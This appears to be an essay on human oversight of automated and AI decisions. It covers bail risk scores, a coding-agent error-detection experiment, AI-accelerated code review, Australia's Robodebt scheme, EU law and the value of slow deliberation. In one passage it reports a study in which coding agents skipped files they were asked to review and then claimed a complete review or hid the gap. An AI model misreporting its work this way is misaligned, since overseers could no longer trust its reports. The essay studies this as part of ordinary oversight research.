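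A judge's task also involves more than prediction. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) considers the possibility that a risk score makes officials give more weight to risk and less to other aims, such as a defendant's liberty. If so, officials could make worse decisions even when their predictions improve.

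All of these participants were laypeople, and real judges have sometimes behaved quite differently. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consult a risk assessment. It recommended immediate release without a financial condition for 90% of defendants, but the share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level. The judges were not deferring to the tool, perhaps partly because the public blames a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime, but rarely hears about a harmless person who stayed in jail.

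The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a software fault made the county's risk tool show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. They had evidence that did not depend on the score, from the caller's account and the family's records, whereas Green and Chen's participants had little more than the five facts the model had already used.

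### Supervising a coding agent

Software is convenient for studying oversight because researchers can plant an error and see who finds it. After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment in which 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that an automatic check caught in two, and contained an error that the check missed in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

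Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors with usable results, or 39%. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners 17%, although these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of these they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to review its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the error, but in five of those they did not recognise it. In one task, the agent's code was meant to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A participant could rerun the example many times without noticing this, while a single test with a charge and an equal refund would have shown a balance other than zero. To think of that test,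 they would need some idea of what might be wrong.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. More time may help people find errors, but fixing an error also takes time, so the gap does not show how much extra time would help. Feedback seems to have helped. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and their success rate rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. They did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Practice with the tasks could explain part of the gain.

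A visible failure also made people more alert, perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a failed check, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. They also warn that the tasks were short and artificial and that the errors varied widely in difficulty. One participant said the work felt low-stakes and so did not deserve much effort. That is a limitation of the experiment, but people who approve routine cases all day might feel the same.

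### When code arrives faster than people can review it

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double engineers' output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they are merged. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

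| Measure | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share that the company merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, though the researchers attribute only about a 1.5-fold increase to AI itself. The company also had more active developers, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Reviewers handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment.

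Careful human review increased in absolute terms, even though its share of pull requests fell. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests, and 21% of them received a written comment, so the number with comments rose by about two thirds. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11% of the old total to 32% of the new one.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. Review may have held up, with people concentrating on the changes that needed them and AI reviewers handling the rest. Or more errors may have gone unnoticed, which the revert rate would miss because developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem. For example, if 5% of changes are faulty and developers notice 40% of the faults soon enough to revert them, the revert rate is 2%. If 8% are faulty and developers notice only 25%, the revert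 rate is still 2%, but the share of changes with an undetected fault doubles from 3% to 6%.

He and colleagues looked for other signs of trouble. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the same repository than with a new feature. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. The researchers could not tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but that their measures would miss outages, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. To decide between the two explanations, someone would have to examine a random sample of the unreviewed changes in depth, or plant known errors as Dissanayake and colleagues did.

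A third possibility is that human review had never caught many faults. The company would then have lost little protection by cutting it, but review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues. If fewer people understand the system, the company may not notice the problem until something breaks and nobody knows where to look.

AI reviewers are not a simple replacement for people either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of coding agents that were told to review files. The agents skipped files in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs they claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap.

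Open-source projects show a more mixed pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects at 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for those with signs of AI use was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when contributors, rather than pull requests, are weighted equally, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among "fleet operators", contributors associated with heavy use of agents, the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, and later fell below 30%.

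*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that project members closed most AI-assisted pull requests without any explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the existing code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The reverse was true of changes written without AI. When people do review AI-written code, however, they seem to work harder at it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

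Review counts may also understate the amount of oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers start overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan its work, before there is any code to review. A developer who carefully limits what an agent may touch might reasonably read less of its output, but the pull request would be recorded only as unreviewed.

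### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is one of the best-documented failures of automated administration. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called it a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report.

Australians on unemployment and similar benefits report their income every fortnight, and each payment depends on that fortnight's income. The welfare agency had long compared these reports with annual tax records. When the two disagreed, staff investigated the most suspicious cases, about 20,000 a year, and could ask employers for payslips. Under a scheme that began in 2015, the agency divided a person's annual income by 26 and assumed that they had earned that amount every fortnight, unless they could show otherwise. From 2016 an online system did this calculation and issued debts, largely without staff examining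 the cases. At the scheme's peak, the agency started about 20,000 cases a week.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and reports no income for the other half. The system would average the annual total of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight. It would therefore show 13 fortnights of undeclared income, although every report was accurate. This error was most likely for people with irregular work, who are also among the most likely to need benefits.

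When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in June 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Officials could have known about the problem before the scheme started. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. In March 2017, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The government did not appeal and kept using averages. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not easily learn of the ruling. The Royal Commission also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. The government did not stop relying on averages alone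 until November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began and 32 months after the first ruling. It announced refunds in May 2020 and agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

The root cause was the averaging rule, not speed. In the scheme's first year staff applied the rule by hand, which produced unlawful debts more slowly. A fast system that used each person's actual fortnightly pay would have avoided most of the errors. But automation multiplied the errors and removed the step that used to catch them. The agency could not have gone from 20,000 cases a year to 20,000 a week while still collecting payslips, which would have shown that the averages were wrong.

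Institutions slowed the correction more than computers did. Human review after the fact worked in March 2017, in that a competent person with legal authority examined a case and identified the error. But the tribunal could correct only the case in front of it, and the people who could change the rule had reasons not to. The government had already counted the expected savings in its budget.

The government abandoned the Ofqual grades four days after students in England received their A-level results. Hundreds of thousands of students had learned their grades on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' predictions. By contrast, Robodebt's letters reached people one at a time, often about income from years earlier, and many recipients no longer had the payslips to prove the agency wrong.

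### What European law requires

Since 25 May 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

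A company might try to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign each one. The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidelines that a token gesture does not count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A bank employee's signature on the loan refusal therefore does not necessarily take the score outside Article 22.

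Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, credit, welfare and policing. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

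Under the postponed timetable, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the listed purposes, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR would clearly have stopped a scheme like Robodebt in Europe. The AI Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, such as Robodebt's rule of dividing annual income by 26. The GDPR covers simple software, but a government could try to rely on its exception for decisions authorised by law. Neither law limits how many cases one person may review or sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

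### Whether to require a human reviewer

Ben Green, co-author of the experiments on risk scores, argues that laws of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to do things that the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. Requiring oversight may then legitimise a flawed system, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public could also review and reject the plan before adoption.

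In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the blame despite having had little control over the failure. This "moral crumple zone" protects the system and its makers, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

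An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety operator, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The US National Transportation Safety Board named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for failing to guard against the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. She was partly responsible, because she had a duty to watch the road and could have braked. But Uber had chosen to rely on a kind of sustained attention that people are known to be bad at.

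The EDPS agrees that adding a person does not guarantee better results and should not serve to deflect accountability. It calls for better-designed oversight, in which a system stops or alters its actions in conditions it was not built for, passes unclear cases to a person in time, and shows its confidence level and the reasons for it. The interface should encourage the operator to think critically.

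There is some evidence that interface design can reduce overreliance on AI advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people either commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's advice or wait for the advice to appear. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations of the advice did, but participants liked them least. They also take longer, so reviewers can check fewer decisions.

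Passing unclear cases to people runs into the same limit. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that finds a conflict between income records and the income a person declared. Every Robodebt case began with such a conflict, so this approach would have sent all of them to staff who had previously handled 20,000 a year. The agency would still have had to hire many more people or pursue far fewer debts, though either would have been better than what it did.

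The number of cases people need to review also depends on how well a system's uncertainty estimates match its mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make the combined results 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. An organisation that chose between them on accuracy alone could end up with about a third more review work than it needed.

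Green's demand for evidence and the EDPS's design remedies are compatible, since an agency could test a design before relying on it. Airport security software already tests screeners by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and recording whether the screeners notice. This also makes targets more common, which may help screeners find the real ones. A welfare agency could insert cases with known errors, and give each reviewer fewer cases if too many errors got through. But the agency would use its own rules to decide what counts as an error, so Robodebt's staff could have passed such a test by approving every correctly calculated average.

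## What is slow human deliberation good for?

To find the flaw in Robodebt, someone had to ask whether averaging income was lawful; checking the arithmetic would not have revealed it. People often defend slow human decisions because they leave room for such questions. That defence combines five separate reasons: better judgement, a chance to contest a decision, legitimacy, respect for the person concerned, and time for values to change. The evidence for some of these is much stronger than for others, and not all of them require a human.

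Debates about automated decisions usually concern the input data and the results, but Susser (2022), in *Decision Time*, argues that speed matters in its own right. People's actions unfold over time, so a quick judgement can misread them. People also judge each other for purposes beyond finding the truth, such as deciding whom to lend to or teaching someone how to behave, and speed can help or hinder those purposes. Susser separates four aspects of speed: duration (how long a decision takes), timing (when it comes), frequency (how often it comes) and "lived time" (how people experience it). He argues that making a decision faster can change what kind of decision it is, but not that speed is always bad.

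### Better judgement

The simplest reason to take longer is to make fewer mistakes. In a standard psychological model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, a person adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold $a$ in favour of one answer or the other. If the evidence favours the right answer at an average rate $v$ and the noise has a strength of 1, the chance of error and the average decision time are

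$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{2av}}, \qquad T = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

With $v = 1$, a threshold of 1 gives 12% errors in 0.76 units of time. Raising it to 2 gives 1.8% errors in 1.93 units, and raising it to 3 gives 0.25% in 2.99. The first extra unit or so of time removes most of the errors, leaving few for the next to remove. If $v$ is zero, the evidence favours neither answer, and the person has a 50% chance of being right however long she waits.

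This model does not require a person. Susser cites A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, who find the same tension between speed and correctness throughout computing.

A decision can also come before the evidence exists. Susser imagines a post that reads like a death threat until later messages show that the sender was joking with a friend who had lured him to a surprise party. A human moderator who saw only the first post could wrongly remove it, just as a filter could, and a filter that waited an hour might avoid the mistake. But later messages may not explain the joke, and waiting would leave a real threat up for that hour.

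Pressure for speed can make people less accurate too. Susser calls this "re-calibration", a shift in how much weight an organisation gives to competing values. In his example, from Virginia Eubanks's account of Indiana's automated welfare enrolment, a contract measured how fast call centres responded but not whether they decided correctly, so staff closed cases prematurely.

Discussion can improve judgement more than time alone. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, students had to work out which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of those working alone found the answer, compared with 75% of groups. The puzzle has one correct solution, and someone who sees it can usually explain it to the others, which is rarely true of political questions.

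The best-known evidence on political questions comes from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. A random sample of the public answers a survey, reads balanced briefing papers, discusses them in small moderated groups, questions experts, and answers the survey again. In 2019 more than 500 American voters took part in one over a long weekend. Support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40% among Republicans, and support for giving government bonds to newborn children fell from 62% to 21% among Democrats.

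These are large changes, but a changed opinion is not necessarily a better one. The weekend also combined reading, expert advice and discussion, so the totals do not show which of these mattered. An experiment within an earlier deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, isolated the effect of the formal discussions by varying the order of the topics. Discussion had a much larger effect on views about sharing tax revenue between towns, which few people had considered before, than on views about expanding an airport, which locals had argued about for years. People may gain most from deliberating about questions that are new to them.

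Discussion can also make people more extreme. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in separate groups. The liberal groups mostly became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. Fishkin's groups were politically mixed and had moderators and balanced papers. Both kinds of group took time to deliberate, so the different results probably had more to do with how the organisers set up the discussion than with the time spent.

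Trained officials can be inconsistent even when they have time to consider a case. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombians seeking asylum at one US immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. A 2011 study of Israeli parole boards reported that favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero over each session and recovered after a food break. Critics replied that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last in a session, so tiredness may explain much less of the pattern than the study suggested.

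A fast rule may do better than such officials. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) that an algorithm deciding whom to jail before trial in New York could have jailed up to 42% fewer people without increasing crime. This was a simulation, and the researchers had to infer how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Judges may also have aims other than preventing crime. But even if the true reduction were a quarter as large, accuracy could not justify slow human judgement in bail hearings.

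### Waiting for a mood to pass

Some decisions improve simply because the person making them calms down. Under a handgun waiting period, a buyer typically waits two to seven days before collecting the weapon. Anger and suicidal impulses tend to be brief, so the delay may outlast them, and people who want a gun for a passing reason may not bother to buy one.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, tested this with US data from 1970 to 2014. Over those years, 44 states (counting Washington, D.C.) had a waiting period at some point. The researchers compared how gun deaths changed in states that adopted one with how they changed in other states over the same years. Their main equation is

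$$r_{st} = \alpha_s + \lambda_t + \beta W_{st} + \gamma B_{st} + \delta' X_{st} + \epsilon_{st}$$

Here $r_{st}$ is the logarithm of the death rate in state $s$ and year $t$. The term $\alpha_s$ accounts for lasting differences between states, and $\lambda_t$ accounts for changes that affect every state equally. $W_{st}$ is 1 if the state has a waiting period and 0 otherwise, $B_{st}$ is the same for background checks, $X_{st}$ contains measured factors such as poverty and alcohol consumption, and $\epsilon_{st}$ is the unexplained remainder. The effect of a waiting period is $\beta$, and a value of about −0.19 corresponds to a 17% fall in the death rate.

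The researchers estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by 17%, or about 36 a year in an average state. They got the same percentage when they looked only at 1990 to 1998. In 1994 a federal law, the Brady Act, imposed a five-day wait on 19 states that had not chosen one, which makes it less likely that some local change caused both the policy and the fall in deaths. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, so would-be killers do not seem to have switched weapons. The researchers calculated that waiting periods in the 17 states that had them prevented about 750 gun homicides a year.

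The method cannot account for everything that differed between states over time. Luca and colleagues give policing tactics, drug use and exposure to lead as examples. They also estimated a fall of 7 to 11% in gun suicides, but that result did not hold up when they allowed each state its own long-term trend.

Other studies have found different effects. Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, also used changes in state laws over time, and accounted for the length of the delays. They found no significant change in homicides but a 2 to 5% fall in gun suicides. Koenig and Schindler (2023), in *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides*, studied a six-month nationwide surge in gun demand in 2012 and 2013. Handgun sales rose less in states that delayed purchases, probably because fewer people bought on impulse, and homicide rates there were about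 2% lower by comparison. This effect is much smaller than the 17%, but does not directly contradict it, because it covers all homicides during an unusual period.

RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), which summarises the American research institute's review, warned that rigorous evidence on many widely discussed gun policies was still surprisingly limited. According to Arnold Ventures' *Amid Shifting Legal and Political Landscapes*, a later edition of the review did not include waiting periods among the three kinds of policy with the strongest evidence of their effects. A 2025 study by Arnold and Priestley estimated that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by about 5% and all suicides by about 2%. According to ICPSR's summary, *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, the effect was largest in counties at least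 50 miles from a state without such a law, perhaps because some buyers who live closer drive across the border to avoid the wait. On this evidence, waiting periods probably save lives, but the 17% figure is at the high end and is not settled.

Enforced delay can also do harm. In 2015 Tennessee began requiring women seeking an abortion to attend counselling in person at least 48 hours beforehand, which meant an additional trip. Jason Lindo and Mayra Pineda-Torres (2021) estimated that this raised the share of abortions in the second trimester by 53 to 69%. Later procedures cost more and carry greater medical risk. The extra trip is a far more serious obstacle for women without a car or paid leave. A handgun buyer whose former partner is threatening her might also have good reason to object to a five-day wait.

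### A chance to answer back

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a welfare agency must offer a hearing before it stops someone's benefits, because a person who wrongly loses them may have nothing to live on while she appeals. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court decided that disability benefits could be stopped without a full hearing first, though it knew that a final decision usually came more than a year after payments stopped. It weighed what the person stood to lose, how much a hearing would reduce the risk of error, and what the hearing would cost the government, much as the formula for the value of waiting does.

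The two cases depend on what Susser calls timing, and automation makes it easier to act before anyone can object. A bank's software can block a payment while the customer is still making it, and a platform can stop a post before it is published. Preventing harm is often better than punishing it later, but Susser describes three dangers that the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain saw in perfect enforcement. It locks in the errors of badly written rules. It removes a practical limit on government power, which is that officials cannot catch everyone. It also prevents breaches that the supposed victim would have tolerated, as when a musician is happy for fans to share a song without permission.

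An appeal can correct some of this, but handling appeals may take up the time saved at the start. Susser calls this "displacement". Social media companies sped up moderation with software, made many mistakes, and eventually had to build slow appeal systems to deal with the complaints. A company that measured only the time to the first decision would have overestimated its efficiency.

People also need the means to use that time. Those who received Robodebt notices had some chance to respond, but many no longer had payslips from years earlier. When a lender's credit score changes constantly in response to data from many sources, a borrower may not know which item to dispute, and Susser notes that this makes the score harder to challenge.

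The US Constitution gives defendants the right to a speedy trial because slow justice is itself a harm. Susser cites this right as a counterexample to the idea that more time is always better. A defendant may be in jail while she waits, so courts accept a deadline even if they never hear some relevant evidence.

The cost of waiting for benefits can also be measured in lost earnings. In *Does Delay Cause Decay?* (2015), David Autor and colleagues studied applicants for US disability insurance, who generally have to stay out of substantial work while they wait. Some happened to get slower examiners than others. An extra 2.1 months of initial processing reduced applicants' annual earnings years later by about 5%. Slower examiners are not necessarily more careful, since processing time includes time when nobody is reviewing the file.

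### Decisions people can call their own

Voters often accept a government they voted against, because they had a fair chance to choose another. In *Between Facts and Norms*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas defends a more demanding version of this idea, that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it after taking part in a reasoned discussion. No real parliament meets that standard, but the standard explains why a good rule can still seem illegitimate if nobody had a chance to discuss it.

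Discussion takes time, and two social theorists whom Susser draws on argue that democracies have less and less time for it. William Scheuerman describes a traditional division of labour in which legislatures act slowly to make lasting laws and presidents or prime ministers act quickly. As events speed up, governments concentrate on immediate problems, and power moves from the legislature to the executive. Congress authorised military force within days of the September 2001 terrorist attacks, and Susser observes that the law still gave presidents wide freedom to act more than two decades later.

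Hartmut Rosa distinguishes three kinds of acceleration: in technology, in social change and in the pace of daily life. They leave governments with more decisions to make and less time for each, so democratic institutions cannot keep up with the society they are supposed to shape. Rosa sees a similar effect on individuals, who lose the stable priorities that would give their lives direction.

These are broad historical claims, and it is hard to test how much of the shift in power comes from speed. A deadlocked legislature may also shift power to the executive by failing to act. Procedures that slow a legislature also protect whatever law already exists. The US House of Representatives passed an anti-lynching bill in 1922, but opponents in the Senate blocked it with a filibuster. Congress did not make lynching a federal crime until 2022. The additional century did little to improve deliberation,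 and the delay harmed the people who most needed the law.

There is better evidence that participation makes people accept decisions. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) reports an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages. Some chose local development projects through meetings attended mainly by village representatives, and others chose them by direct vote. The projects were much the same, but villagers who could vote were far more satisfied and more willing to contribute. A vote is quicker than a long discussion, so in this case having a say mattered more than the length of deliberation.

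People can judge a procedure fairer when they are allowed to speak, even if what they say cannot change the decision. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) gave students a goal for a task. Students who could give their opinion before the experimenter fixed the goal judged the procedure fairest, but those who could speak only afterwards still judged it fairer than those who could not speak at all. An organisation could exploit this by holding consultations it intends to ignore, so people's feeling that a decision is legitimate is poor evidence that it is.

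Susser's "lived time" concerns this feeling. He speculates that people may refuse to accept decisions that come too quickly and too often for them to understand or challenge. But few people object to automatic traffic lights, probably because their purpose is obvious and everyone gets a turn.

### Owed by one person to another

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka argues that defendants would lose something if a machine replaced human judges, even if it always reached the same verdict as the best of them. Judges have duties to the people in their courtrooms, as doctors do to their patients. When their decision may ruin someone's life, they owe that person what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, the respect due to anyone simply for being a person. Giving it requires understanding what the decision means for that particular life, endorsing the decision as one's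 own and feeling its weight. Susienka thinks a machine cannot do this because it has no self-awareness and does not share human vulnerability.

An official who only reads out a machine's verdict does not meet this standard either. Susienka doubts that letting officials override the machine would help much, because they would be under pressure to agree with it. She also thinks that officials who stop making hard decisions lose the ability to make them and the habit of asking whether the law is just.

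Her argument depends on the premise that machines cannot recognise a person. She considers the objection that future machines might, and replies that they still would not stand in the relationships that give rise to the duties. This reply seems right for a doctor who has treated someone for years, but weaker for a judge who has never met the defendant and will see them for ten minutes.

Susienka also objects that a statistical prediction judges a person by what happened to others. The stronger part of this objection is that a prediction uses only some facts about a person, who may reasonably want someone to listen to the rest. But Susienka goes too far in claiming that probability reveals nothing about an individual case. A patient would want to know that an operation kills one in three people like her, and an experienced judge also relies on what happened in similar cases.

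A harder objection is that giving some people recognition might deprive others of their freedom. If Kleinberg and colleagues' estimate is even roughly right, keeping human bail decisions would mean jailing people who could safely have gone home. Those people might prefer an accurate machine to a judge who feels how serious a mistake would be. Susienka accepts that someone who has met biased officials may choose the machine, and that it may sometimes be the best available option. She would let the public decide when people have a right to a human decision, and suggests starting with cases that concern liberty, health and close relationships.

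Slow, careful decisions are already a privilege that some people get and others don't. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Facebook sent posts by politicians, celebrities and other prominent users to a programme called XCheck, where better-trained staff reviewed them before any removal. Ordinary users got the fast and error-prone system. US lenders install devices that can disable a car as soon as the borrower misses a payment, but mainly in the cars of people with poor credit, while other borrowers get time to catch up. Susser groups these cases under "temporal fairness" and argues that giving some people more time implies that they are worth more.

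The privilege also harmed other people. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, found in 2022 that XCheck took more than five days on average to reach a decision. Posts that broke the rules could stay up during that time, when they were likely to attract the most attention. Giving everybody the same slow review would be fairer between users but would leave many more harmful posts up.

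### Time for values to change

People sometimes deliberate because they do not yet know what they want. In 1996, 27% of Americans told Gallup that the law should recognise same-sex marriages, and in 2021, 70% did. A fast and accurate system that carried out the majority's wishes in 1996 would have served values that most of the country no longer held by 2021. It also would not have helped the same-sex couples who were waiting for recognition.

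The American philosopher John Dewey thought every adult in a democracy should take part in forming the values that people live by together. Susienka draws on him to warn that a machine that inferred everyone's preferences from their data would leave people feeling they had nothing to contribute. It would also capture only the preferences they already held, before anyone had tried to change their minds.

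Sandberg uses the term "change budget" for the amount of change that a person, an organisation or a piece of software can absorb and still be recognisably the same. The budget depends on how much changes rather than how much time passes, so faster information processing uses it up sooner. But he thinks that a gradual transformation can preserve an identity that a sudden one would destroy, and the people affected are more likely to accept it. If a hospital replaced its whole way of working in a weekend, staff might no longer know which of their old duties still applied, whereas over five years they could object to the changes that mattered to them.

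The idea is attractive but vague. Sandberg gives no way to measure the budget and accepts that what counts as identity depends on the observer. Gradual change is also risky, because people may accept many small steps that add up to a change they would have refused. Slowness protects their values only if somebody occasionally compares the present with the starting point.

Individuals need time to change as well. Susser distinguishes checking whether someone has broken a rule, such as by leaving a permitted area, from assessing a person, such as whether she is likely to repay a loan. Checking a rule more often makes enforcement more precise. Assessing a person constantly gives her less time to notice and correct a mistake before it counts against her, and leaves less room for what he calls grace. However, frequent assessment can also help someone whose finances have recovered, since a score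 updated only once a year would hurt her chances for longer. How soon a system stops counting an old mistake may matter more than how often it checks.

### What requires a person and what only requires time

One way to separate the reasons is to imagine a machine that takes as long as a person, and then a person who decides instantly.

Delaying a machine's decision is often enough to improve judgement, without human deliberation. A machine can wait for the rest of a conversation as well as a moderator can, and a date on a gun shop's calendar can enforce a cooling-off period. Neither delay nor human deliberation is necessary when the evidence is complete, people agree on the aim, and someone has tested the rule. For example, a correct pension payment is no better for arriving a month late. The exception is when the person has relevant information that the machine lacks.

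A person affected by a decision needs time to contest it, because she has to find out what happened and gather evidence. A machine could perhaps correct a wrong date of birth if she pointed it out. But if she objects that the rule is unjust, she needs to reach people with the authority to change it.

Legitimacy requires people to take part, though usually in choosing the rules rather than in applying them to each case. Once a community has agreed on the rule for a traffic light, the light can change automatically. If Susienka is right, respect requires a person in the gravest cases. The verdict needn't take months, but it can't be instant, because listening to somebody takes at least a few minutes.

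Forming values requires both people and time. A machine could work through arguments about values much faster than people can, but people who had not followed those arguments would have no reason of their own to change their minds.

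## What happens when war and crises leave little time to decide?

On 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile bases in Cuba. He and a group of advisers, later called ExComm, discussed how to respond in secret for six days before he announced a naval blockade. People who want leaders to have more time in a crisis often cite those six days.

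### The Cuban missile crisis

In his memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969), Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, recalls that most of the advisers at first thought an air strike against the missile sites was the only option. By the third evening a majority favoured a blockade, but some changed their minds again when the president questioned them. The next day, the advisers split into groups, wrote rival plans and criticised each other's drafts. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued that the United States could tighten a blockade later, whereas an air strike would have to cover every military installation in Cuba and would probably lead to an invasion. The president chose the blockade on 20 October. The following morning, an air force general told him that even a large surprise attack might not destroy every missile.

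Robert Kennedy believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks". The political scientist Graham Allison, in *50 Years After Cuban Missile Crisis*, reports that Kennedy had no doubt that, in the first 48 hours, his brother would have chosen an air strike followed by an invasion. Allison quotes one of Kennedy's handwritten notes, "if we go in, we go in hard". But the historian Sheldon Stern, the first person outside ExComm to hear recordings of its meetings, thinks Kennedy almost certainly wrote the note on 27 October, near the end of the crisis. The note is therefore weak evidence of what the president would have chosen in the first two days.

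The 24-hour judgement is the recollection of one participant, Robert Kennedy, and the recordings contradict much of his memoir. He presented himself as a steady opponent of attacking Cuba. *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Mark White, 2007) uses transcripts and minutes to trace what he actually said.

| Date | Robert Kennedy's position, according to White |
|---|---|
| 16 October | Prefers an invasion to an air strike and wonders about a pretext for one |
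| 17 October | No longer mentions an invasion |
| 18 October | Tells the president privately that he prefers a blockade |
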